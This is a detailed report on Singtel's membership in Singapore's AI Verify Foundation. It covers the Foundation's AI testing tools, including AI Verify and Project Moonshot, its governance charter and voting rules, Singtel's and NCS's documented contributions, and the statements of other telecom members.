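# Singtel's membership in Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

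## The AI Verify Foundation and the testing it promotes

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company in Singapore that maintains open-source software for testing artificial intelligence (AI) and runs a community of member organisations around it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the Foundation in June 2023 and owns it outright. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecom operator, is a General Member, which is the lower of the Foundation's two membership tiers and carries no vote.

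Singtel's best documented contribution is to Project Moonshot, the Foundation's toolkit for testing applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Singtel among seven design partners and contributors to the toolkit's launch in May 2024. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) also names Singtel among more than 20 industry participants in the consultations on a starter kit for testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

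### Origins and mission

Governments had largely agreed on principles for responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency, but companies had no standard way to demonstrate that they followed them. IMDA built AI Verify to provide standardised tests for this purpose. It gave this reasoning in its 2023 launch release, *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future*, which PR Newswire and Microsoft published in slightly different versions, Microsoft's with a fact sheet attached.

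Starting with tests also suited Singapore's way of regulating. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, describes the tool as part of a light-touch approach in which the government offers companies guidance on AI. In the fact sheet, IMDA argued that AI regulation can work only once the supporting tools and standards are ready, and that most of them were still under development. Singapore then had no plans for a general AI law. IMDA presented its technical work as groundwork for rules that might come later.

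IMDA and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission released AI Verify at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in May 2022. It was a minimum viable product, an early version with just enough in it for outsiders to try and criticise. According to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), ten companies from different sectors had taken part in testing and feedback. NCS, Singtel's technology services subsidiary, was an early participant, as were Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. An international pilot then attracted interest from more than 50 companies, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS. IMDA describes these companies only as interested, which does not establish how many ran a test.

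On 7 June 2023 Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the Foundation at a conference in Singapore. At the same time, IMDA released the AI Verify code as open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the code and build products on it. IMDA argued for both steps on the grounds that methods for testing AI were still immature and the government could not develop them without help from companies and researchers.

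The AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes a three-part mission. The Foundation aims to build a community that contributes to testing frameworks, code, standards and good practice; to provide neutral ground where organisations can work together on testing and governing AI; and to increase the use of AI testing through education, outreach and marketing. A company can take part in the last two without contributing any code or test data, so membership alone is weak evidence of technical work.

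### How the AI Verify toolkit works

AI Verify consists of a testing framework and a software toolkit that runs the tests and compiles the results. The framework is based on 11 principles of AI governance, each with testable criteria and testing processes. The criteria can overlap because the same practice may be relevant to more than one principle.

The toolkit uses process checks for all 11 principles, which means the company works through a checklist and documents what it has done. Only fairness, explainability and robustness also have technical tests, which run on the model itself. Fairness here means avoiding unintended discrimination. Explainability is how far people can understand what drives a model's outputs, and robustness is how well the model holds up when its inputs are altered or unexpected. The other eight principles have only process checks. They are transparency, accountability,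 safety, security, reproducibility, data governance, human agency and oversight, and a final principle that combines inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. A company can therefore get a good result for security in an AI Verify report without anyone attacking the model, because the result reflects the company's account of its own practices.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, a test begins with the design of the report. The user either lays out the results to be shown, such as a bar chart of fairness metrics or a pie chart of how far the system meets the safety criteria, or picks a ready-made template. That choice determines which technical tests and process checks the user must complete. The user then supplies the model as a saved file, and any datasets and settings the tests need. The toolkit runs black-box tests, feeding the model inputs and examining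 the outputs without looking at the model's internal workings. It then combines the test results and the completed process checks into a report. The software runs inside the company's own computing environment, so the company does not have to hand its model or data to IMDA.

To test a model that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject", for example, a lender would load it into the toolkit along with a set of past applications. A fairness test could then compare the model's error rates for different groups of applicants. For human oversight, which has no comparable measure, the lender would document who can overrule the model, and how. The toolkit suits such a model because, at its 2023 release, it handled common kinds of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes or predict a number.

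Use of AI Verify is voluntary, and a company does not have to join the Foundation to use it. Singtel's membership alone does not show that the company has tested any of its own models with the toolkit.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that AI Verify sets no ethical standard and has no pass or fail. A finished report records only how one model performed on particular tests with particular data, and how the company answered the process checks. IMDA's fact sheet warns that AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is completely safe or free from risk and bias. A company can still use the report to back a claim about its model with results that customers or auditors can read, and it may find weaknesses to fix. The company may assess itself or bring in an outsider, and the choice matters a great deal because a company that assesses itself picks the data, tests and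 report layout, and has the most to gain from a flattering result.

The Foundation has since tried to make outside testing easier to trust. Chee reported that in October 2026 IMDA announced the first five firms accredited under the Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Resaro is also a Premier Member, the Foundation's upper tier. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a firm's technical testing but not process and audit governance, so it offers little assurance about process checks, which are the only checks used for eight of the 11 principles.

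### The move to generative AI and agents

The largest gap in 2023 was generative AI. The toolkit that IMDA opened to the public that June could not test LLMs, even though they featured heavily in the launch publicity. Chia (2023) reported in *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA* that the Foundation intended to address generative AI, and described a discussion paper by IMDA and the AI company Aicadium on risks such as convincing falsehoods, bias and copyright disputes.

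Since May 2024 the Foundation has offered separate software, Project Moonshot, for testing LLM applications, while the original toolkit remains the tool for traditional models. The *AI Verify Testing Framework* now includes a version for generative AI, with a tool in which companies document their practices and generate a summary report. The report shows how closely a company's practices match the framework, but it doesn't measure how the company's chatbot behaves. In April 2025 the Foundation also integrated Veritas, which lets financial institutions use AI Verify to meet the testing requirements of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator.

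Agents required another change of method, because a correct final answer does not show that an agent behaved acceptably in reaching it. The October 2026 kit therefore covers the result along with which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. Singtel's documented contributions are to the Foundation's newer work, Moonshot and the agent kit, whereas NCS took part in developing the original AI Verify.

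### Membership growth and the roles of IMDA

At launch the Foundation had seven Premier Members: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, which belongs to the Singapore state investor Temasek. The launch release lists "more than 60" General Members in PR Newswire's version and "more than 50" in Microsoft's. The higher figure is probably more accurate, since Chia wrote a day later that the whole Foundation had at least 60 industry players.

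Membership had reportedly passed 120 by May 2024. The latest available count is 200 companies, from *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future* (2025), IMDA's annual report for 2024/25. IMDA wrote there that membership had tripled in the last year, which seems inconsistent with the May 2024 figure, since growth from 120 to 200 is an increase of only two-thirds. Tripling to 200 implies a starting point of about 67, close to the number at launch, so IMDA may have counted from an earlier date. It is safer to say that membership roughly tripled in the two years after the launch.

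Nearly all of that growth was in the lower tier. The Foundation now lists nine Premier Members: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. Aicadium is no longer a Premier Member, and its endorsement now appears in the Foundation's *What our general members say*. By these figures, Singtel is one of roughly 190 members without a vote.

As a Premier Member, IMDA appoints one representative to the Governing Committee, which guides the Foundation's strategy and product plans. Under the AI Verify Foundation's Membership Charter, that representative has one vote, the same as the representative of Google or IBM. But IMDA also owns the Foundation, which is a company, and no other Premier Member has comparable control over it.

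IMDA also regulates Singtel. Its *List of Facilities Based Operators*, the register of companies licensed to run telecom networks in Singapore, lists both Singapore Telecommunications Limited (Singtel) and its mobile arm. The mobile arm's licence, IMDA's *Licence to Provide Facilities-Based Operations* (2017), includes obligations on matters such as service coverage and emergency calls. In December 2025 IMDA fined Singtel S$1 million over a fixed-line outage in October 2024 that had disrupted calls to the emergency services. According to The Star's *Singtel fined S$1mil for fixed line voice outage* (2025), the law allows penalties of up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of a provider's annual turnover. IMDA had earlier fined two rival operators, M1 and StarHub, a total of S$610,000 for internet disruptions in 2020.

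Singtel belongs to an organisation owned by IMDA, which also licenses Singtel's networks and can fine the company. There is no public evidence that IMDA pressed Singtel to join or that Singtel expected favours in return, though a company in that position could have joined to please its regulator. Singtel is not the only member IMDA licenses, since Google's Singapore company is on the same register. Singtel's help with Moonshot in 2024 did not spare it a fine the following year.

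## Singtel's General Membership and what it commits the company to

Singtel is a General Member of the AI Verify Foundation, as shown by its statement on the Foundation's page for General Members. In the three-sentence statement, Singtel calls AI a key enabler of innovations that will transform industries and consumer experiences, and says it is helping to advance the "transparent, ethical, and trustworthy deployment of AI" through its collaboration with the Foundation. Singtel names no product, test or date. Twilio, an American communications software company, uses much of the same wording in its own statement on that page, so the phrasing is weak evidence of any plan particular to Singtel.

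It is less clear when Singtel joined. At the launch in June 2023, IMDA named Adobe, DBS, Meta, SenseTime and Singapore Airlines as General Members, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023). IMDA gave those five as examples from a group of more than 50 and linked to the full list, so Singtel's absence proves little. The Foundation credits Singtel as a design partner for Project Moonshot's launch in May 2024, but that does not show it was already a member. Singtel's statement was on the Foundation's page by 31 July 2026. Neither the launch release nor the Foundation's pages give a joining date, so Singtel could have joined at any time between June 2023 and July 2026.

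### Who sits on the Governing Committee and who votes

Under the AI Verify Foundation's Membership Charter, each Premier Member appoints one representative to the Governing Committee. Those representatives elect a Chair, who may bring in others, known as Appointed Representatives. Only the Premier Members' representatives can vote, but Appointed Representatives, observers, invited guests and the Foundation's staff can attend meetings.

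A Singtel employee could therefore attend Committee meetings without having a vote. The Chair could appoint one, or the Committee could invite one to a discussion of, say, tests for customer-service chatbots. The Charter does not reserve the position of Chair for Premier Members' staff, so on a literal reading the representatives could elect someone from Singtel, who would then have a casting vote in a tie. There is no public sign that any of this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the Committee's proceedings are confidential unless it waives confidentiality. The Committee may hold open community meetings but does not have to.

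The Committee's powers are narrower than the launch publicity implied. Rajah & Tann's client update *Ensuring the Responsible Use of AI* (2023) said that the Premier Members would set the Foundation's strategic directions and development roadmap, as IMDA's fact sheet had. Under the Charter, the Committee provides "guidance" on strategy and membership matters, and sets the direction only of the product roadmap. A company like Singtel would still most want to influence the roadmap, because it determines which kinds of AI system the free tools can test.

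The Committee's stated goal is consensus, and it votes only when it cannot otherwise move forward. A meeting can take decisions only if at least two-thirds of the Premier Members' representatives attend. The AI Verify Foundation listed nine Premier Members in November 2026, so the quorum is six, assuming each member has a representative in post. A simple majority decides a vote, so four votes are enough when six people attend, and the Chair's casting vote breaks a tie. Changing the Charter takes two-thirds of all the representatives, however many attend, which is also six.

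The table compares these thresholds with those for the seven Premier Members of June 2023, applying the current rules to both line-ups.

| | Seven Premier Members (2023) | Nine Premier Members (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives needed for a quorum | 5 | 6 |
| Votes that carry a decision at a bare quorum | 3 | 4 |
| Votes that carry a decision with everyone present | 4 | 5 |
| Votes needed to amend the Charter | 5 | 6 |
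| Singtel's votes | 0 | 0 |

Four of the nine representatives can thus decide a matter for a community of about 200 organisations. Four can also block decisions by staying away, because the remaining five can meet but cannot decide anything, and four can defeat an amendment to the Charter by voting against it.

Under a slightly different rule, votes held electronically without a meeting need a majority of "all Governing Committee representatives". It is unclear from the Charter whether this phrase includes Appointed Representatives, who cannot vote. If it covers only the nine people who can vote, a majority is five. If it also covers Appointed Representatives, the Chair's appointments can raise the threshold. One appointment, for example, would bring the total to 10 representatives and the threshold to six.

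A Technical Committee might one day give General Members another way to participate. The Charter leaves its composition and responsibilities to the Governing Committee, which is to form it "at an appropriate time". The AI Verify Foundation used the same wording in August 2025 and has not changed it since. Singtel has engineers who could serve on the committee, but the Charter gives General Members no right to a seat.

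### Members by contract only

According to a footnote to the Charter, Premier and General Members are not members under the Foundation's constitution, and they have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act 1967 gives to members of a company limited by guarantee. Such a company, a common form for non-profits, has members instead of shareholders. They promise to contribute a set amount if the company goes into liquidation, and in return they have legal rights such as voting at general meetings.

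Singtel's relationship with the Foundation rests on a contract, the membership agreement, as do Google's and IBM's. The Charter gives no reason for this arrangement, which lets IMDA, the Foundation's owner, admit any number of organisations without giving any of them legal control. Singtel does not take on a company member's liability for the Foundation's debts simply by joining.

The footnote describes the Charter as guidance and leaves each member's contractual rights and obligations to the agreement, but the Charter prevails if the two conflict. If Singtel's agreement gave it a vote on the roadmap, the Charter would override that term. Six Premier representatives could also amend the Charter without Singtel's consent, and the new wording would, on its face, take priority over any conflicting term in Singtel's contract. The agreement determines whether Singtel has any protection against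 such a change, such as a right to notice or to leave.

### How the Premier tier has changed

Since the launch, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Resaro have joined the Premier tier, and only Aicadium has left it. Seven of the nine current members are American technology companies. IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, but the two companies hold two of the nine votes because the Charter counts votes by representative and has no rule about related companies. No telecom operator was a Premier member at launch or is one now, so Singtel has to persuade companies from outside its industry if it wants to change the roadmap.

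Aicadium's move from Premier to General membership shows that a company can change tiers and stay in the Foundation. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, an annex to the launch release, Aicadium wrote that it was "proud to be a premier member". By 31 March 2025, the AI Verify Foundation listed the company on its General Members page, with a statement that it was "proud to be a member". The rest of the statement was the same, including a commitment to developing technical audits and third-party test labs. Aicadium doesn't explain the change in the later statement, and the two documents show only that it happened at some point in a period of nearly two years.

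Singtel's statement may be much older than the page it appears on, since Aicadium's stayed on display for years with one adjective removed. Singtel's statement could date from the day the company joined, so its presence does not show that Singtel has done anything recently.

### Rights over code and documentation

The Charter is most specific about intellectual property. Anyone who contributes new code to the Foundation must license it under Apache 2.0, and the Foundation releases its code under the same licence. Contributors also sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a standard declaration that they wrote the code or have the right to submit it. The contribution process must bind non-members and their employers to the licence too. Singtel could therefore contribute code on much the same terms without being a member.

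If Singtel contributed code that tests whether a chatbot quotes the right roaming charges, anyone could use, change and sell it, including rivals such as M1 and StarHub. The Apache licence would also let them use the code even where it would otherwise infringe Singtel's patents, so a company with valuable patents has reason to check its code before submitting it.

Singtel could instead keep the test to itself. Under the Charter, a member alone owns any intellectual property it creates using the Foundation's open-source code, and alone bears any liabilities. Singtel could build the roaming test on the Foundation's software, sell it to other companies and share nothing, as long as it met the Apache licence's modest conditions, such as keeping copyright notices. Singtel would be liable if the test infringed someone else's rights. The clause gives members legal reassurance but adds little in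 practice, since the Apache licence already allows non-members to build on the code and keep their own additions.

The technical documentation for the AI Verify toolkit has a different licence, Creative Commons Attribution 4.0. It lets anyone copy and adapt the material, even commercially, if they credit the source.

The Charter has no specific terms for test data, and its documentation clause covers only the AI Verify toolkit, not Project Moonshot. This gap is notable because the foundation now also tests language models, and a benchmark consists largely of questions and expected answers, which a company could supply without writing any code. The Charter does not settle who owns test questions that a member provides, though the membership agreement or a separate contract may.

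### What Singtel must do, and what it only says it is doing

The Charter does not require Singtel, as a General Member, to test an AI system, publish a result, contribute code, lend staff or attend a meeting. Its rules on licensing and sign-off apply only when a member chooses to contribute, so Singtel could comply with the whole Charter without taking any action.

Members also decide whether to publish their results. On its website, the Foundation invites AI Verify users to write up their experience and asks which model they tested, which version of the toolkit they used, what difficulties they met and what they did afterwards. Answers would be far better evidence of testing than a statement of support, but the Charter does not require Singtel to provide them.

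Any firmer duties would be in the membership agreement, since the Charter leaves each member's benefits and responsibilities to that contract. Neither the agreement's text nor a membership fee appears to be public. The AI Verify Foundation states that it and IMDA charge nothing for guidance or introductions in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which matches companies with specialist testers. However, the Sandbox is a separate programme, so this does not indicate that membership is free.

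Without the membership agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether Singtel pays to belong, or whether Premier Members pay more for their votes. Nor can they tell how long the membership lasts, how either side can end it, or what Singtel may claim about it in marketing. The agreement could also require testing. That seems unlikely as a standard term, because the General Members include trade associations such as the Asia Internet Coalition, which may have no AI systems of their own to test. But the Charter refers to members' "respective membership agreements", and Singtel's could differ from a trade association's. Outsiders can therefore say only that the Charter does not require testing, not whether Singtel's membership as a whole does.

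In its public statement, Singtel says it is already helping to advance trustworthy AI, but it makes no promise that a customer or regulator could later check. For example, it does not commit to testing its chatbots with Moonshot or publishing an AI Verify report on a model that affects customers. The statement expresses support for the Foundation's aims, and nothing in the Charter makes it binding.

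### Singtel's own AI rules

The rules that bind Singtel's staff come from the company itself. Singtel reported in its *Sustainability Report 2024* (2024), which covers the year to March 2024, that it had introduced an interim policy on generative AI across the group. The policy guides employees on responsible use of generative AI tools for personal and business purposes. Singtel also set up safeguards to give management oversight of generative AI projects, and explained the rules to staff at team meetings and forums. It had begun work on a "holistic AI policy", citing the risks of infringing intellectual property and compromising customers' privacy.

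Much of this deals with a different problem from the one the Foundation's tools address. A policy on employees' use of AI might govern whether someone in a call centre can paste a customer's complaint into a public chatbot. Project Moonshot would help test whether a chatbot Singtel runs for customers leaks data or gives false answers. The management oversight is closer to the Foundation's work, since a manager could ask for test results before approving a project, but Singtel does not describe any such requirement in the report.

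The report's passages on generative AI mention neither the Foundation nor AI Verify. Singtel does raise concerns there about fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, which are all among AI Verify's 11 principles. But these ideas appear in AI guidelines around the world, so the overlap does not show that Singtel drew on the framework. Moonshot may be missing because it launched two months after the reporting year ended, but timing does not explain the absence of the AI Verify toolkit, which had been openly available for most of that year. Singtel does mention its links with IMDA elsewhere in the report, noting that the company and six group entities, including NCS, received the agency's Data Protection Trustmark, which certifies their data protection practices.

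A year later, Singtel had replaced the interim rules with a more formal responsible AI framework and policy. In the *Group CEO Review* for the year to March 2025, group chief executive Yuen Kuan Moon wrote that these were meant to provide "essential safeguards" and that Singtel was training employees to use AI and data responsibly. By then Singtel described itself as a user of AI, a provider of AI products and an enabler that supplies the infrastructure. Testing is more pressing when a company provides AI to customers, since a faulty product can fail for many clients at once. Yuen did not mention the Foundation or AI Verify, or say whether the new framework requires tests before a system goes into use.

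Singtel may use the Foundation's tools even though these documents do not mention it. A company can run AI Verify on its own computers without telling anyone, and an internal policy could require the toolkit without a chief executive's summary mentioning it. But the documents do not connect Singtel's membership to its internal rules.

Singtel was still working on its internal rules in 2026. TelecomDrive's *Singtel, Digital Industry Singapore partner to dive AI transformation* reports that Singtel announced a multi-year AI programme with Digital Industry Singapore, a government office. In the first phase, the office is to help Singtel's Singapore business hire and train AI specialists and establish "governance and technology frameworks". Singtel filed its 2026 sustainability report with the Singapore Exchange on 30 June. The filing notice, *Annual Reports and Related Documents* (Singtel, 2026),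 gives the reporting period and the name of the attached file but no details of AI policy, so it does not show whether Singtel now connects its own rules to the Foundation's tests.

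## What Singtel and NCS contributed to the testing tools

In April 2022, 14 months before the Foundation existed, NCS tried out an unreleased alpha version of IMDA's AI Verify software on a transport project. This was the Singtel group's first known work on these tools. Singtel's own contribution came two years later, with Project Moonshot.

### NCS and the Land Transport Authority

The Land Transport Authority (LTA) is the government agency that plans Singapore's roads and public transport. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) lists NCS and the LTA as a single entry among the ten early participants, which had "tested and/or provided feedback". This could mean anything from running the software to commenting on a draft.

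In IMDA's *Annex A*, a set of endorsements issued with the release, NCS's chief executive, Ng Kuo Pin, wrote that NCS had tested the alpha version of the software on "one of our projects in the transportation sector". In the same annex, the LTA's chief executive, Ng Lang, wrote that a "joint project with NCS" had contributed to the early testing. They were very probably describing the same project.

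Neither of them named the system, said what it did or reported a result. Ng Lang wrote that the LTA was at a "nascent stage" of exploring AI for its work processes, so the system may have been an internal or trial one rather than one that passengers relied on. It is unclear whether IMDA changed anything because of the test. IMDA had little time for large changes, since it launched AI Verify in late May, less than two months later.

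Singapore Airlines, another of the ten, has published much more. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*, the airline tried AI Verify on Joey, a chatbot that answers employees' human resources questions. The early toolkit did not support the kind of language model that Joey used to find and rank documents, so the airline relied on the framework and process checks where it could. It then changed its development process to test against the relevant principles at different stages. The Foundation also has an account of a pilot by STRIDES Digital, a transport company, on a model for charging electric vehicles. NCS and the LTA do not appear to have published anything similar.

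NCS has published more detail about a later project. Its *Assuring trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a testing method that NCS developed in the Foundation's sandbox with AIQURIS, an AI assurance firm. The two companies tried the method on a career-guidance chatbot in Singapore. Simulated users held multi-turn conversations with the chatbot, a second language model scored the replies against written criteria, and the team compiled the results for the people deciding whether to deploy it. NCS does not say how often the chatbot failed, or whether the Foundation has added any of the method to its own software.

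### Singtel's part in Project Moonshot

IMDA released Moonshot as an open beta, a public trial version, on 31 May 2024. Its launch release, *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (PR Newswire, 2024), gives four examples of partners IMDA worked with to keep the tool "useful and aligned with industry needs". The AI Verify Foundation later credited seven "design partners and contributors", only two of which are among those four.

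| Organisation | IMDA's launch release | Foundation's later list | Role described around the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singtel | Yes | Yes | No specific role |
| DataRobot, an AI software company | Yes | Yes | Integrated Moonshot into its own platform |
| IBM | Yes | No | "Design partner and contributor", in its own words |
| Temasek | Yes | No | No specific role |
| GovTech, the Government Technology Agency | No | Yes | Supplied a tool for detecting vulgar Singlish |
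| MLCommons, an AI benchmarking group | No | Yes | Agreed to develop a common safety benchmark |
| Thomson Medical, a healthcare group | No | Yes | No specific role |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | No | Yes | No specific role |
| Damo Academy, Alibaba's research arm | No | Yes | No specific role |

Singtel appears on both lists, so IMDA probably did not include it by mistake. But the lists do not reliably show what each company did. The Foundation's list omits IBM, although OpenGov Asia (2024) quotes an IBM engineer who described the company as a design partner and contributor. The Foundation's list also combines those two roles, so it does not show whether Singtel gave advice, supplied material or did both.

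Neither IMDA nor the Foundation specifies what Singtel contributed to the testing tools. It could have suggested requirements, written test questions, lent staff or offered a chatbot for a trial. IMDA's remark about industry needs suggests requirements and feedback, but that is an inference from one phrase about all the partners. By contrast, Abdullah (2024), in *S’pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*, reported exactly what GovTech had provided. OpenGov Asia quoted IBM, DataRobot and MLCommons at the launch, but not Singtel.

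The software doesn't obviously show what Singtel or NCS contributed either. The AI Verify Foundation's introduction to Moonshot gives Tamil-language and medical tests as examples of the tool's specialist benchmarks, but mentions none for telecoms.

### How Moonshot tests an application

A user first connects Moonshot to the application. For models from providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, this takes only an access key. A company that runs a chatbot on its own server has to write a connector, a short piece of code that sends questions to the chatbot and returns its answers.

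The user then chooses the benchmarks, each of which draws on a dataset that pairs prompts with correct responses. A "recipe" combines datasets with a way of scoring the answers, and a "cookbook" groups recipes to be run together. One sample question, from the AI Verify Foundation (2024), is whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The correct answer is "false", and a model that has little information about Singapore's food could easily get it wrong.

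Software can score a true-or-false answer by checking for an exact match, but a chatbot's free-form replies are harder to score. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, explains the trade-offs. Counting the words two answers share penalises correct paraphrases, because "sofa" does not match "couch". A second language model can compare meanings instead, but it may score the same answer differently from one run to the next or favour longer answers. IMDA therefore advises companies to have human experts check a sample of the automated scores.

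In red teaming, a tester opens a session and sends prompts to one or more applications, trying to provoke behaviour that their designers wanted to prevent. Moonshot supplies prompt templates and attack modules. Some of the modules generate hostile prompts automatically, since human testers can try only a limited number. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary customers would run into it.

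Finally, Moonshot produces a web report with charts and a separate file of detailed results for further analysis. The company can run the software on its own systems and decide who sees the report.

### An invented example

Suppose a telecom company plans to launch a customer-service chatbot. Before testing it, the company sets a pass mark of 85% for factual accuracy. It writes 200 questions about tariffs, contracts, roaming and faults, with answers taken from its own documents, and runs them through Moonshot. The chatbot gets 176 right, or 88%.

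A different set of 200 questions would probably produce a slightly different score. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. For this score, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12/200), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 83.5% to 92.5%.

The chatbot scored six answers above the pass mark, since 85% of 200 is 170. But the interval extends below 85%, so the chatbot's true accuracy could still fall short. A chatbot with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would score 176 or more about 14% of the time. The whole interval would be above the pass mark if the chatbot answered 179 of 200 questions correctly, or scored the same 88% on about 450 questions. IMDA suggests 100 to 200 prompts for a wide topic, so a company can follow that advice and still get a result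 this uncertain. The company should decide before the test whether the score or the bottom of the interval must reach 85%.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are typical of what customers ask. It does not measure how much the chatbot's answers vary when someone repeats a question, so IMDA recommends running at least part of the test more than once.

An average can hide serious faults, too. If 20 of the 200 questions were about roaming charges and the chatbot got 12 of those wrong, it would be right only 40% of the time on roaming and 93% of the time on everything else. The overall score would still be 88%, and some customers would get unexpected bills. The company would find this problem only by reading the 24 wrong answers. The Foundation recommends this kind of review alongside confidence intervals.

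This test does not show whether the chatbot declines questions outside its job, such as requests for medical advice. The chatbot might also reveal another customer's details, give in to a manipulative prompt or lose track of a long conversation. For some of the most serious harms, such as illegal content, IMDA recommends a limit of zero failures on the benchmark instead of a percentage.

The tests can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in 200 questions. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA estimates. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a fault is only about 63%.

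### How Moonshot has changed since 2024

Moonshot has moved from one-off tests towards routine checks. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* project page still labelled version 0.7.6 a beta in February 2026. IMDA has also released a general-availability version, which it considers ready for normal use. Companies can build this version into their software release process so that a new model or update triggers the tests before customers see it.

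Its first tests are for question-and-answer applications, which would include many customer-service chatbots. The tests check for false or invented statements, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Users can add the results to the summary report for the AI Verify Testing Framework.

The supply of ready-made tests has grown more slowly. In January 2026 IMDA marked only two of its recommended benchmarks as available in Moonshot, one from MLCommons for unsafe content and one from Meta for prompts that try to override an application's instructions. IMDA was still developing its benchmarks for facts about Singapore and Singapore law. Even when those are ready, a telecom company will have to write its own questions about tariffs and contracts.

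Companies can also influence Moonshot by having their applications tested. In February 2025 the Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which outside specialists tested generative AI applications that were in use or about to be. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, one aim of the pilot was to identify what Moonshot should focus on.

### Singtel's tests of its own chatbot

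Singtel has tested a customer-service chatbot, though it isn't clear whether it used Moonshot. NCS (2025) describes a small proof-of-concept trial by Singtel, NCS and a cybersecurity laboratory that NCS runs with the National University of Singapore. They tested two systems already in use: Shirley, a generative AI chatbot for customer enquiries, and a predictive model that gives Singtel's staff insights into contract renewals.

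The team adapted four open-source toolkits to assess the systems against ten responsible AI principles that Singtel had defined. Existing toolkits had run slowly, produced shallow reports and struggled with Singtel's data. NCS says the new version cut testing time from nine hours to minutes and could trace a risk to particular prompts or features.

NCS does not name the four toolkits. Moonshot and AI Verify are plausible candidates because both are open source and together they cover chatbots and predictive models, but many other tools also fit that description. NCS also does not publish the systems' scores or say whether the team offered its improvements back to the open-source projects. If Moonshot was one of the four and the Foundation received the improvements, they would be Singtel's most concrete known contribution to the Foundation's tools. For now, the work is evidence that Singtel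 tests some of its AI, with help from its subsidiary rather than an independent tester.

TechNode Global reported that Singtel began piloting an upgraded version of Shirley with Sierra, a conversational AI company, in late January 2026. The new version understands Singlish and lets customers complete transactions without staff. It therefore needs new tests, including tests of what happens when it misunderstands a request and acts on it.

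### Whether membership explains the work

NCS did this work in 2022, before the Foundation existed, so the work cannot have resulted from membership. More likely, early work on AI Verify led companies to join later. At least five of the other organisations credited in 2022, including Google and DBS, were members when the Foundation launched, and NCS is now a member too.

Singtel's case is harder to judge because its joining date is unknown. At least two of the four partners in IMDA's launch release had links to the Foundation from the start, IBM directly and Temasek through Aicadium. But other organisations became involved in different ways. MLCommons signed a memorandum of intent with the Foundation two days before the launch, and GovTech, as a government agency, could help IMDA without joining the Foundation. Neither IMDA nor the Foundation describes membership as a condition of being a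 design partner.

IMDA had reasons to approach Singtel whether or not it was a member. IMDA wanted advice from industry, Singtel handles many customer enquiries, and IMDA had already worked with NCS. Membership could still have helped by putting Singtel's staff in touch with Moonshot's developers, but only if Singtel joined before the developers finished the design. If Singtel joined after May 2024, membership played no part in its work on the launch version.

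## How other telecom and industry members took part

Besides Singtel and NCS, the Foundation's telecom-related General Members include Telenor, a Norwegian network operator; the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association; and the suppliers Amdocs, Qualcomm and Twilio. These five have issued statements of support, but none is known to have published test results through the Foundation. Some members from other industries have had outside firms test their AI applications.

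### What the telecom members say

Telenor is the only network operator besides Singtel on the AI Verify Foundation's page of General Members' statements. Telenor writes that it has guiding principles for responsible AI across its companies, but does not mention testing or the Foundation. The GSMA describes its own AI for Impact initiative, which helps mobile companies use AI accountably, but does not commit to using the Foundation's tools.

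StarHub and M1, Singtel's rivals in Singapore, are not named on the Foundation's page of member statements. Some statements omit the member's name, but the page is in roughly alphabetical order, and no unnamed statement appears where StarHub's would be. The two unnamed statements just before the Ms, where M1's might be, come from a consultancy and a developer of compliance software for finance. Either operator could still be a member without a published statement.

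Amdocs makes the most specific promise. It says it "will be embedding AI Verify toolkit into our service offerings" and hopes to extend this work from Singapore to Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the United States. Amdocs is best known for the billing and customer-management software it sells to telecom operators, but its statement discusses financial services and banking, so telecom customers may not have benefited even if Amdocs kept the promise. Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, writes about AI that runs on the device itself and hopes to contribute to a common governance framework, but does not say what it would contribute.

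Twilio's statement matches Singtel's almost point by point. Each company presents itself as a leader in communications technology, refers to "industries and consumer experiences", and says its collaboration with the Foundation supports trustworthy deployment. Both statements end by mentioning the safety of everyone who uses the technology. One company may have adapted the other's text, or both may have worked from the same draft. Two consecutive statements elsewhere on the page are identical. Many members also explain why AI testing matters to them and then why they joined, so the Foundation probably asked members to address both points.

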